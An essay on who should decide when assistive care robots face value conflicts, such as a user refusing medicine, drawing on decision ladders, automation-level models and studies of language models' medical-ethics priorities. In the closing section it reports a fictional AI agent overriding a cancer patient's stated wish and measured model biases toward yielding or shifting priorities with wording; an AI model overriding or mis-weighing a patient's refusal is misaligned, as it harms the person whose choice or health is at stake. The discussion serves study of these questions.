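# Who decides what when a robot assists: dividing decisions between people and assistive robots

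## Assistive robots, the people around them, and the decisions at issue

An assistive robot helps a person (the user) with daily living, therapy or care, either by physical action, such as lifting a spoon or fetching a cup, or by speech and prompting. Much of what it does is routine movement, but some of its actions involve a conflict between values, and somebody has to decide, in advance or on the spot, which value takes priority.

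Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) examine such a case in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. A care robot tracks a user's medication times. When a timer goes off, the robot announces that a medicine is due, and the user refuses it. The medicine may be insulin, which a person with diabetes must take routinely to stay well, or a vitamin tablet, which the user can miss without significant harm in the short term. Some medicines are needed at once, such as an inhaler during an asthma attack, while others, such as an antibiotic, can wait a couple of hours. The refusal may be the user's first or the tenth in a row.

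The robot could drop the matter, offer the medicine again later, call for help, or keep trying to give the dose. Preventing harm is a reason to keep trying, at least with insulin, but respect for the user's refusal is a reason to leave them alone. Should the decision belong to the user who said no, the doctor who prescribed the drug, the daughter who arranged for the robot, or the company that wrote its software?

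The case is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues leave interviews with real patients, carers and clinicians to future work. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a similar case, in which a reminder robot detects that a resident has not taken a dose. The robot can report this immediately to an off-site care worker or offer a second reminder. The care worker also reviews the record of the robot's interactions several times a week. This problem is slightly easier because the resident may simply have forgotten the dose, whereas a refusal appears to be a decision.

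### Kinds of assistive robot, and where they are in use

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) divides care robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots help with fetching, carrying and lifting, or support a person's movement. Socially assistive robots offer conversation and company, or connect the user with other people.

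The assistive robots in ordinary use are mostly the simpler ones. Companies have sold wheelchair-mounted arms and table-top feeding devices for more than a decade, though that doesn't show how many people own one in 2026. The user typically steers such an arm directly, but newer designs add software that guesses what the user is reaching for and helps the arm get there. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of these designs, including an arm controlled with a joystick or a sip-and-puff tube. It still lists proof of benefit in real-world settings among the open problems.

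Leineweber and colleagues give Pepper as an example of a socially assistive robot. Pepper is a talking humanoid that care facilities have used as a fitness instructor and storyteller. They add that the Japanese government subsidises care facilities' purchases of robots. They searched the literature in early 2023, so their examples show that some facilities have used these robots, but not how common the robots are now.

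Home humanoids have reached the testing stage. The best documented is NEO, a soft-bodied robot 168 centimetres tall from the American company 1X. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production, that finished robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, and that it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. The Robot Report gives an early-access price of $20,000. In one early press trial, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a human operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO throughout, and the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water, spent two minutes folding one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged in July that the hardware was impressive but that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it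 could handle everyday chores. Helping elderly parents or people with disabilities is a later goal, and the company says in eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that it is still refining those uses, so NEO is not yet an assistive robot.

The robots closest to the refused-medicine case are still in research. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from the ALMI project, which used a mobile manipulator (a wheeled base with an arm) to support a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which software enforces a set of ethical rules on a care robot while it operates. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) combines the Pepper robot with a language model to help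 people with dementia manage their medicines. Townsend and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists dressing robots, which help with shoes and clothing in close contact with the body, as development projects.

The robots now in people's homes mostly leave value conflicts to humans. Researchers have equipped other robots to handle such conflicts, but these are not yet in homes, so nearly all the evidence on how to divide these decisions between people and robots comes from prototypes, simulations and questionnaires.

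### The people who may have a say

A stakeholder is anyone with a legitimate say or interest in what the robot does. In the medicine case, the user comes first because it is her body and she is the only person certain to be there when she refuses. Family members may know that she always refuses tablets before breakfast. A paid carer may know that she also refused yesterday. The clinician knows the effects of missing a dose and how long it can be delayed.

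Other people who may never have met her also influence these decisions. A remote operator drives or supervises the robot from elsewhere and sees the home through its cameras; NEO's operators are 1X employees in the United States. The provider, such as a care home or a home-care agency, supplies the robot as part of a service and decides whether anyone will be available to answer its calls at night. The developer decides whether the robot has a calling function. Regulators set limits on operators, providers and developers.

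Published lists of stakeholders differ in whom they include and how they group them. Leineweber and colleagues sort the ethical issues they found in 248 publications by three affected groups: care recipients, care providers and facilities, and society with its healthcare system. They count informal carers as providers, so a daughter who looks after her mother is in the same group as the institution she may be arguing with. Townsend and colleagues at one point name patients alongside health practitioners and carers, but when they later list the stakeholders for the medicine case, they include doctors, nurses and carers and omit the person refusing the medicine.

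*RobotValues* (2026), an evaluation of household robots in situations where human values conflict, considers a wider range of people. Its scenarios can include in-laws, roommates, guests, service workers and relatives living elsewhere, if they are present or materially affected. It also lists the robot as a stakeholder, with an instruction to treat it as the acting system and to ascribe no rights or feelings to it. This listing is a bookkeeping device, because a robot without interests has no stake in the outcome, even when it controls what happens.

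One group also cannot safely speak for another. *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs* (Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) compares design work with people who have dementia, mild cognitive impairment or cancer against the wishes of healthcare workers. Both sides wanted empathy and personalisation, but they disagreed on the robot's role, the services it should provide and the concerns it should address.

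### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Engineers and ethicists use the same word for different things. Robot autonomy is how much a robot senses, plans and acts without human input. A person's autonomy is deciding for themselves about their own life. When the researchers behind *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked care-home residents, relatives and staff about autonomy, all of them connected it with the resident's ability to make decisions and act on them. One relative said of a robot that invites residents to therapy: "It should motivate but not decide." The plainer term for this is self-determination, which leaves "autonomy" free for the robots. ("Shared autonomy", the phrase in Farhadi and colleagues' title, belongs on the engineering side; the older name for it is shared control.)

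A robot's independence can come at the expense of its user's, but treating this as a trade-off between the two leaves out a third party. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, warn that robots have a large capacity to interfere with people's behaviour and decision-making, and that robots for disabled people need particular scrutiny.

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 adults to read four descriptions of the same wheeled household robot. The participants rated on a five-point scale how much sense of agency, meaning the feeling of control over one's actions and their results, each version would give them. The first version ran on the manufacturer's program and could start some chores unasked. The second learned tasks from the user's own demonstrations. A professional operator drove the third remotely,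 and the user drove the fourth.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. The predicted score is 3.4 for the robot that the user drives. It falls by 0.9 points if the robot acts autonomously and by 2.0 if a third party is involved. If both apply, the total drop is 1.9 rather than 2.9, because the two effects overlap. The predicted scores are then about 2.5 for the robot that the user has taught, 1.5 for the one running the manufacturer's program and 1.4 for the one under a professional operator. The operator's robot has no autonomy in the engineering sense, but it leaves the user feeling about as powerless as the fully autonomous one does.

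The sample is small and young (ages 18 to 34), and the participants were judging descriptions, not living with a robot. Feeling in control is also different from making the decision. One scenario resembles the medicine case, with the robot fetching a prescribed drug while the user recovers from surgery. Participants strongly favoured driving the robot themselves in this scenario and ranked the fully autonomous version last. Some of them doubted that they could drive it well, and a user who cannot work a controller may not have that option. Teaching or instructing the robot beforehand may then be the most practical way to keep a say in what it does, so the timing of people's input matters.

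### Design time, set-up and run time

Design time is the period before the robot goes into use, and run time is the period while it is in use. Set-up is the last part of design time, but it has its own name because the robot now has a particular user, with their own medicines and habits.

NEO involves all three kinds of decision. At design time, the developer blocked all cooking in the first version for every customer. At set-up, the owner can mark places that the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. At run time, the owner admits a remote operator to a session by voice command or by phone. Earlier choices narrow later ones, sometimes unintentionally. For example, smartmania.cz points out that a robot barred from the bathroom for privacy will not clean it either.

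In the medicine case, developers decide at design time whether to give the robot a means of calling for help. Calinescu and colleagues derive this capability from the duty of care, arguing that a robot that can recognise that a patient is unwell should also be able to alert someone. During set-up, a clinician can record which of the user's medicines are critical, and the user can say whom she wants the robot to call. Care-home residents in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* wanted choices of this kind, such as whether the robot should only remind them of therapy or also walk them there and back. The user's refusal comes at run time, as does anything a carer says when the robot calls.

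People can easily mistake when a decision was made. The software in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* enforces its rules at run time, while the robot is working, but specialists in such rules reviewed them beforehand, so the judgement was made at design time.

Before the robot goes into use, there is time to consult lawyers, ethicists and patients, but none of them can know what a particular user will say on a given day. At run time the facts are known, but there may be only two minutes to act on them.

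### One meal, many decisions

The stakes are most obvious with medicine, but an ordinary meal better shows how many decisions there are and how much they differ. The ALMI researchers worked with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose tasks for the robot to help with, including cooking a simple pasta dish. The robot brings the ingredients and reminds the user of the steps. Calinescu and colleagues add rules for announcing meals and for emergencies. The table lists some of the decisions involved in such a lunch and one plausible way to allocate each.

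| Decision | What it turns on | Who might settle it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| What time is lunch? | Habit, appetite, medication | User, with a carer's help, at set-up |
| The user is busy at lunchtime: interrupt or remind later? | Regular meals against being left in peace | Stakeholders choose a default at design time; the user can overrule it at run time |
| Pasta, or something else? | Taste, perhaps against a medical diet | User at run time, with a clinician's advice from set-up |
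| Which route from cupboard to table? | Distance and obstacles | Robot at run time |
| How soon to repeat "add the pasta"? | Safety against nagging | User and carer at set-up, then adjusted in use |
| The smoke alarm sounds: call for help? | Safety, with almost no time | Developers and stakeholders at design time |
| The user is on the floor and does not agree to a call | Preventing harm against respecting a refusal | Disputed, like the refused insulin |

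A feeding arm would divide the meal into even smaller decisions: which item comes next, when to raise the spoon, how close to bring it to the lips, and when to stop. Some of these choices are purely geometric, and nobody needs to consult a family about them. Others look like matters of geometry or scheduling but also involve value judgments. If a robot interrupts a phone call to announce lunch, its timer setting gives regular meals priority over the user's conversation, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

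The decision in each row can also be split. With the smoke alarm, the robot can detect the sound and place the call, while people decide beforehand that a fire justifies calling without asking. Townsend and colleagues split the decision about refused medicine in the same way, using a decision ladder, a diagram that traces a decision from the first alert to the final action.

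## The stages of a decision and who can carry out each

The decision ladder comes from industrial control rooms. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, studied how operators ran power plants so that designers could build displays suited to the way operators think. He focused on how a single person reasons. Other researchers later used the same diagram to divide a decision among several people and a machine, which is a more demanding use.

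### Skill, rule and knowledge levels

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen distinguishes three levels at which people control what they do. At the skill level, a person forms an intention and carries it out with practised movements, without conscious attention. A carer bringing a spoon to someone's mouth keeps it level but could not explain how. At the rule level, a person in a familiar situation follows a stored procedure, which may come from experience, a colleague or written instructions. A carer who gives the white tablet after breakfast and the blue one at night is following rules and can state them if asked.

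People work at the knowledge level when no stored rule fits the situation. They have to state the goal, think of possible plans and test each one against the goal, either by trying it or by working through the likely result. Rasmussen observes that at the rule level the goal often stays implicit. The carer may give the blue tablet for months without thinking about what it is for, and its purpose becomes important only when the user starts refusing it.

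A person can also use the same observation differently at each level. Rasmussen calls it a signal when it continuously guides a movement, a sign when it sets off a stored rule, and a symbol when the person reasons about what it means. He illustrates the difference between signs and symbols with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge based on the emergency procedure, which its designers had written for a different kind of accident. Another described looking for the right procedure when none existed.

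A user's "no" is a sign if the listener simply applies the part of a rule that deals with refusals, and a symbol if the listener wonders why she said it and finds out, for example, that her daughter gave her the insulin an hour ago.

### The steps of the ladder

Rasmussen (1974) developed the ladder in *The human data processor as a system component* from observations of operators starting up a power plant and recordings of what they said as they worked. He assumed that a novice has to take every step in the full sequence, and that training then lets people skip some.

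Suppose an alarm in a boiler room activates the operator, putting her on alert. She checks the instruments for information about temperatures and flows. She diagnoses a blocked cooling pipe, which gives her the system state, meaning what is wrong. She then predicts the consequences for safety, for output and for her other work. These may conflict, since a shutdown would protect the boiler but cut off the supply, so she weighs her options against her goals at the top of the ladder.

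On the way down, she first chooses a target state, such as the boiler running at half power. She then chooses the task, which is the change that will get the boiler there (less fuel), plans the procedure, which is the order in which to turn the valves, and finally executes it.

The diagram alternates between activities, such as observing, and the states of knowledge they produce, such as having the readings. The three levels of control run from bottom to top. In the version Townsend and colleagues use, the skill level covers activation at the bottom left and execution at the bottom right. The rule level covers the middle of both sides, and the knowledge level covers the top, where someone predicts consequences and compares options with goals.

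Rasmussen calls the sequence very idealised. Real operators jump backwards and forwards, and the activities overlap. His recordings mostly captured what operators knew at each point and little of the thinking in between, so the evidence is stronger for the states of knowledge than for the activities that connect them. But the ladder does not have to describe accurately how people think to be useful for dividing a decision. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2010), an Australian government report, describes the ladder as a tool for analysing what needs to be done, independently of how it is done or by whom.

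### Leaps and shunts

Trained people rarely go through every step of the ladder. A shunt is a shortcut from an activity to a later state of knowledge. A nurse who looks at a pale, trembling man with diabetes may recognise low blood sugar without first listing his symptoms. A leap is a shortcut from one state of knowledge to another. Once she has recognised an asthma attack, she thinks of the inhaler without comparing goals.

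Shortcuts can also run from the right side of the ladder to the left, when a person already has an action in mind but needs more information before taking it. The nurse reaches for the inhaler, then checks how many puffs the patient has already had. The operators Rasmussen studied often worked this way. They sensed from their experience of the plant that a certain job was due, and glanced at the panel to check before starting it.

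Leaps save time and mental effort and are usually right. They go wrong when a new situation closely resembles a familiar one for which the person has a fixed response. An operator who strongly expects a particular job may respond to the alarm without looking at anything else. Rasmussen found that people move on to the next conscious step only when they notice they are unsure, so he wanted displays that would make operators feel uncertain in rare and dangerous situations.

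### The refused medicine on the ladder

Townsend and colleagues apply the ladder to the care robot whose user refuses a medicine. The table follows the first version of their diagram but combines some neighbouring steps.

| Step | In the medicine case | Level | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation and alert | The timer goes off | Skill | Robot |
| Information | The robot recognises that a medicine is due and tells the user, who refuses | Rule | Robot |
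| Diagnosis | The robot compares what should have followed the alert with what did, and checks whether the medicine is critical | Rule | Robot |
| System state | Either the user is refusing a critical medicine, or she is refusing a non-critical one | Rule | Robot |
| Prediction of consequences | What happens if she misses the dose, or if the robot persists | Knowledge | Stakeholders |
| Options against goals | Put preventing harm first, or put respect for her choice first | Knowledge | Stakeholders |
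| Target state | She takes the medicine as soon as possible, or the robot leaves her alone and someone reviews the matter later | Rule | Robot |
| Task | Give the medicine, with backup if necessary, or stand down | Rule | Robot |
| Procedure and execution | The detailed actions | Skill | Robot |

A standard ladder has one downward side, but Townsend and colleagues draw two, because preventing harm and respecting the user's choice lead to different actions. The diagnosis determines which side the robot follows. If the medicine is insulin, preventing harm takes priority and the robot tries to give it, but if it is a vitamin tablet, the user's choice takes priority and the robot doesn't try.

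Their second version keeps the same two goals but adds more facts, which produces four downward legs:

- For a critical medicine needed immediately, such as an inhaler, the robot gives it at once and calls for backup if required.
- For a critical medicine that can wait, such as an antibiotic, the robot has two hours in which to try again or call for backup.
- For a non-critical medicine, the robot leaves the user alone.
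- For a non-critical medicine that she has refused many times in a row, the robot contacts backup once the count reaches a limit.

Townsend and colleagues then turn the four legs into written rules. Of the added facts, urgency matters only for critical medicines, and the number of refusals matters only for non-critical ones. Someone who refuses her insulin ten days in a row would therefore get the same response on the tenth day as on the first, although by then a doctor would probably suspect a settled objection.

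Of the three levels, the robot handles skill and rule, while stakeholders handle knowledge by deciding which goal comes first. Townsend and colleagues justify this division partly by arguing that robots can already follow rules, much as adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but only experienced people can weigh up options in their wider context. This limit may not last. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, from whom they borrow the idea that automation has the same three levels, associated the knowledge level with artificial intelligence and neural networks. Whether people should keep the choice even when a machine could make it is a separate question.

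The last column of the table also simplifies slightly. Townsend and colleagues want stakeholders to contribute on the way up the ladder as well, by advising on how the robot should tell the user that a medicine is due and how it should respond if she refuses. Their advice could affect whether a conflict arises at all, since a user might refuse a dose that the robot announces in front of her visitors but accept it after a quiet reminder.

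Stakeholders make their choice at design time, so nobody goes to the top of the decision ladder when the user refuses. The robot goes straight from the system state to the target state. Rasmussen calls this a leap, and here other people have prepared it for the robot. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) likewise describes experts' shortcuts as a large stock of if-then rules. The robot can use such a shortcut, but it lacks the expert's ability to notice that something is odd.

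This makes the robot's action depend heavily on its diagnosis. Suppose the user refuses her insulin because her daughter has already given it to her. The robot's two possible diagnoses cover only whether the medicine is critical, not why she refused it. Unless the robot learns about the earlier dose some other way, it will classify this as a refusal of critical medicine and try to give her a second dose, which could be dangerous. This would happen even if stakeholders had ranked the two goals correctly.

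Rasmussen and Goodstein had already used the ladder to divide decisions between a plant's designer, its operators and its computer. In one arrangement, the designer works out the priorities and plans for typical accidents in advance, while the operators make the diagnosis because symptoms vary too much to predict. The two sides pass results to each other at the ladder's states of knowledge. Townsend and colleagues also have people set the priorities beforehand, but give the diagnosis to the machine.

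Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that strict obedience to the designer's instructions would be unreliable even when human operators made the diagnosis, because real events are more varied than any designer's categories. They wanted operators to treat the instructions as recommended practice and adapt them, which meant telling operators the reasons behind the design. Their argument comes from engineering experience rather than an experiment, but it applies worryingly well to assistive robots. In a power plant, a trained person applies the designer's instructions, but in a user's kitchen that may be left to the robot, which can't adapt a rule to circumstances the designer left out.

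Another problem arises near the bottom of the ladder, where the task is to "give the medicine" but the user has just refused it. The robot could offer the inhaler again, put it in her hand or hold it to her mouth, and these actions differ greatly in how far they override her. The diagram treats this choice as procedure, at the skill level, even though it raises the original conflict again. Calling for backup only passes that conflict to whoever arrives.

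Townsend and colleagues propose semi-structured interviews with experts as future work, a format earlier researchers have used when drawing ladders for other safety-critical work. Until those interviews take place, the priorities in this hypothetical case are Townsend and colleagues' own illustration of what doctors, carers and patients might choose.

They suggest that the approach would also suit a dressing robot, where privacy may conflict with well-being. Choosing a particular garment could trigger the conflict on the way up the ladder, and the downward legs could offer a different garment or extra help. Parnell, Merriman and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient strategies for socially compliant autonomous assistive dressing robots*, had already studied a dressing robot facing a critical event. The two teams partly overlap, but the 2023 study used a diagram of alternative strategies instead,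 so the ladder is one of several ways to turn a situation into a set of requirements.

### The same case in four stages, and in three

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. It divides these functions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

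*Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of robots that work alongside people on farms, applies a ten-point scale from this model to the decision and action stages. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 4, the robot suggests a course of action, but the person can choose another. At level 6, the robot gives the person a limited time to veto its decision before acting. At level 10, it decides and acts by itself.

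In the medicine case, the robot acquires information when the timer goes off and the user says no. It analyses this information when it works out that she is missing a critical dose. The decision stage could take several forms. At level 1, the user or a nurse decides without any suggestion from the robot. At level 4, the robot asks, "Shall I call the nurse?" and the user can say no or ask for her daughter instead. At level 6, it announces that it will call the nurse in two minutes unless someone stops it. At level 10, it calls without asking or waiting. The action stage is the call, which the robot can place at every level.

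These intermediate arrangements are the model's main advantage here. The ladder, as Townsend and colleagues use it, assigns each step to either the robot or stakeholders, with no obvious place for a suggestion or a two-minute veto. The difference between those two could matter a great deal to a user who is slow to speak or cannot reach a button, because her silence leaves the decision open at level 4 but counts as consent at level 6.

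The four-stage model also leaves out some important distinctions. Its scale refers to "the human" without separating the user, who can use a veto to protect her own refusal, from the doctor, who may use one to override it. The model puts choosing between safety and self-determination in the same stage as choosing which nurse to call. It also describes only the system in operation, so it doesn't count choices that people made earlier. For example, once stakeholders have written the priorities into the robot that Townsend and colleagues describe, its decision stage runs at or near level 10, even though people decided which goal comes first.

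Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) divide robot autonomy into sensing, planning and acting. Their definition, which *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* repeats, adds that the robot does all this to reach a goal that someone gave it or that it created itself.

When the user refuses her medicine, sensing includes hearing her say no and seeing whether the tablet is still in the dispenser. Planning covers everything from recognising the problem to deciding what to do about it. Acting means speaking, handing over the medicine or placing a call. These stages show the physical abilities that the ladder assumes. A robot that cannot tell whether the user swallowed the tablet or hid it in her napkin will misjudge the situation, even if its priorities are good.

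The definition is weak on planning, because it puts deciding whether her refusal should stand in the same category as deciding which way to go round the table. It also doesn't distinguish goals set by a person from goals set by the robot. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a review of the field, similarly disregards where the goal came from when it classifies who controls a robot's actions. It counts a robot as fully autonomous if the robot performs every action by itself, even if a person gave it the task, such as fetching food. By this standard, a robot carrying out a doctor's priorities would get the same rating as one carrying out priorities it had set itself.

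The three models line up roughly as follows.

| Decision ladder | Parasuraman and colleagues | Beer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, alert, information | Information acquisition | Sense |
| Diagnosis, system state | Information analysis | Sense and plan |
| Consequences, options against goals | Decision selection | Plan |
| Target state, task, procedure | Decision selection | Plan |
| Execution | Action implementation | Act |

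The ladder is the most useful of the three for locating a value conflict because only it has a separate step for goals. The four-stage model is better for describing how much say a person keeps when a decision is made. The three-part model is more useful to an engineer checking whether the robot could carry out its share.

### Why a single scale is not enough

Many descriptions of robots leave out the stages and rate the whole robot on a single scale from manual to autonomous. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, which in 178 cases was the degree to which the robot runs without a human operator. Kim and colleagues count the taxonomy by Beer, Fisk and Rogers among the influential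 one-dimensional scales because its three parts still contribute to a single measure of human involvement.

Kim and colleagues object that such scales usually treat involvement as a fixed total, so that a person who does 90 per cent of the work leaves the robot with 10. But a person and a robot can both be heavily involved. Someone steering a remote-controlled robot does almost all the work, while someone directing a swarm of drones may be just as busy even though the drones are also pursuing their own goals. A scale of human involvement gives these two cases the same rating. Kim and colleagues therefore measure human and robot involvement separately, and they treat what people do before run time as separate from both.

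Separate measures solve the problem of the fixed total, but they still don't show who does what. In one arrangement, the robot notices the missed dose, a person chooses what to do and the robot acts. If the ten-point scale is extended to all four stages of the Parasuraman model, it gives this arrangement 10 for acquiring information, 10 for analysing it, 1 for the decision and 10 for the action. If the user's daughter notices the missed dose and tells the robot, which does everything else, the scores are 1, 10, 10 and 10.

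Both sets of scores average 7.75, but in one case a person decides about the refusal and in the other the robot does. A different formula would not solve this problem, because the first robot does more of the noticing and the second does more of the choosing, so neither is simply more autonomous than the other. A single scale can only rank one above the other or score them as equal, and neither result shows who decides about the refusal, which is what the user would most want to know.

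The confusion can also make research findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. They suggest that both results could be correct, because the first study appears to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened and the second by how capable the robot's thinking was.

Dividing the scale into stages does not guarantee good predictions either. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on stages and levels of human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They accept that the interaction between people and automation probably depends on more than information processing. They are concerned with demanding workplaces, but a home with a user, a daughter, a visiting nurse and a robot may be no easier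 to model.

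## The argument that people should settle value conflicts and robots should carry out the result

In the refused-medicine case, Townsend and colleagues have stakeholders rank the goals while the robot does nearly everything else. The argument for this division runs through their paper in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

1. People can split a decision into stages, with one party passing the result of a stage to another.
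2. Robots can do skill-level and rule-level work (practised responses and stored rules) but not knowledge-level work (reasoning from goals).
3. Settling a value conflict is knowledge-level work.
4. Stakeholders know the relevant norms better than the robot does.
5. A robot can carry out the stakeholders' judgement without making any further judgement of its own.

The conclusion is that stakeholders should settle the conflict and the robot should carry out the result. This does not strictly follow from the premises, which are about what people and robots can do, not who should decide. It also requires the assumption that a decision belongs to whoever can make it best, which someone could reject while accepting all five premises.

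### What gets lost when a decision is split

People often split decisions. A doctor prescribes a drug, a nurse gives the dose, and neither has to repeat the other's work. This works as long as the result one person passes on contains everything the next person needs.

A ranking such as "prevent harm before respecting a refusal" leaves out how much harm is at stake and how serious the intrusion would be. Townsend and colleagues concede that this matters. They write that even when preventing harm ranks first, the harm in a particular situation may be negligible compared with a grave infringement of the person's self-determination.

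They also cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that moral factors don't simply add up, because the weight of one can depend on the presence of another. For example, ten refusals in a row may matter more when the medicine is insulin than when it is a vitamin tablet. If Kagan is right, stakeholders have to judge whole cases, because they cannot set the weights of a refusal and a harm separately and leave the robot to combine them.

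Townsend and colleagues accept this and propose that people judge typical cases and extend those judgments to new cases by comparison. But someone then has to decide which typical case a new one resembles, and at run time that decision may be left to the robot.

### Value judgements in recognition and thresholds

When a feeding arm brings a spoon towards a user's mouth, she may turn her head because she is refusing the food, looking at her daughter or about to cough. Telling these apart seems to be a problem of interpreting camera images, at a much lower level than weighing goals.

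Suppose the robot's software estimates a probability *p* that the movement is a refusal. If the robot carries on and she was refusing, it has pushed food at someone who said no, an outcome with badness *R*. If it stops and she still wanted the food, she has lost a mouthful, with badness *S*. The expected badness is *pR* for carrying on and (1 − *p*)*S* for stopping, so the robot should stop when *p* is greater than *S*/(*R* + *S*).

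If both mistakes are equally bad, the robot stops when *p* exceeds 0.5. If an unwanted spoon is four times as bad as a lost mouthful, it stops above 0.2. For a dangerously underweight user, a clinician might reverse the ratio, and the robot would stop only above 0.8. A turn of the head that the software scores at *p* = 0.4 therefore counts as a refusal only with the 0.2 threshold. Whoever chooses the threshold settles a conflict between nutrition and respect for a refusal.

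The medicine case has several such settings. The robot records whether a medicine is critical as a yes or no, though the harm of missing a dose is a matter of degree. Townsend and colleagues take "immediately" to mean within one minute. They suggest that the robot alert a support team after ten refusals of a non-critical medicine. If the user takes a daily tablet, a limit of ten lets her refuse for more than a week before the robot reports her, while with a limit of two it reports her on the second day. They also mention that future robots might monitor a user's emotional state through video, posture and speech. A robot that labels her "confused" could end up deciding whether her refusal counts.

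This weakens the premise that settling a value conflict is knowledge-level work. Ranking the goals for the first time probably is, but part of the conflict is settled at lower levels, through recognition and thresholds, which the argument assigns to the robot. Rasmussen's own levels also weaken the premise, because once stakeholders have ranked the goals, the next refusal of insulin is a familiar situation with a stored rule, even though the values conflict as sharply as before.

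One reply is that stakeholders can set the thresholds too. This works well for some settings, since a user can easily say, "Tell my daughter after three," but it also has drawbacks.

One difficulty is the number of cases. A medicine can be critical or not, its urgency can be low, medium or high, and the number of refusals may or may not have reached the limit, which gives 12 combinations. Adding whether the user seems confused makes 24, and adding whether someone else may already have given the dose makes 48. Many of these will call for the same response, but somebody has to check which ones do.

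Another problem is that people don't think in these quantities. A user can explain how much she minds an unwanted spoon, but she is unlikely to know whether that means 0.2 or 0.3. An engineer has to turn her explanation into a number, using some judgement of their own. The robot still has to decide which side of the line a particular head movement falls on. People and the robot are now both involved at almost every step of the ladder, which is a much less tidy division than one where people settle value conflicts and robots carry out the result.

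### Can machines reason about care dilemmas?

Townsend and colleagues (2025) take knowledge-level work to mean understanding the wider context, knowing the alternatives and predicting what will happen. They claim that machines cannot yet do this, but they didn't test the claim, and they left the possibility of machines learning to make moral choices to future work. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar claim, that medical AI agents have no intrinsic grasp of human goals, emotions or ethical nuance.

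Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, make this argument hard to defend as a blanket claim. Researchers have already built these models into robots for older patients, and the work cited in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) includes a trial in a hospital geriatric unit.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of how consistent the models' moral reasoning is, includes a dilemma about telling the truth to a patient with dementia. One answer predicts that strict honesty could increase the patient's fear and grief near the end of life. It proposes gentle reframing as an alternative to both lying and bluntness, and recommends considering whether the patient used to value realism over reassurance. At least on paper, this answer considers context, offers an alternative and predicts consequences.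 The harder questions are whether models do this reliably and which values their answers prioritise when values conflict.

*PrinciplismQA* (2025) tested models on four principles common in medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Most models did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, especially in practical scenarios, where they often put the patient's choice or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. *Six Interventions* illustrates its warning with a fictional AI agent that does the reverse, recommending palliative care to a cancer patient who has clearly asked for aggressive treatment. The measured bias is better evidence than a fictional case, though the models tested are now at least a year old. A care robot with that bias would probably give in too easily over the insulin.

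Leading models also differ substantially in which values they put first, according to *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which inferred their priorities from their choices in 50 clinical dilemmas, each checked by two physicians. A developer who picks a model for a care robot is therefore also picking a set of priorities, and might change them by accident with a software update.

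A single model's priorities can shift with the wording of the case. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), the stated decision-maker influenced which value a model chose more than any other contextual factor. The odds of choosing the option that served the patient's welfare were 4.23 times as high when the decision-maker was an individual as when it was a committee, and 3.46 times as high when it was a medical team. These estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 1.57 to 11.40), and some shift may be sensible, since committees often have to share resources among many patients. In a home, though, the same sensitivity could lead a robot to weigh the same refusal differently depending on whether it identifies the user or her family's care committee as the decision-maker.

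All of this concerns written answers. In *MedConstBench* (2026), which tests how written statements of principle steer models in medical ethics, a panel of other models gives each answer up to two points for considering and respecting people's preferences, values and objections. It is easier to write well about an objection than to respond well to one, which for a robot feeding someone means noticing the objection and putting down the spoon.

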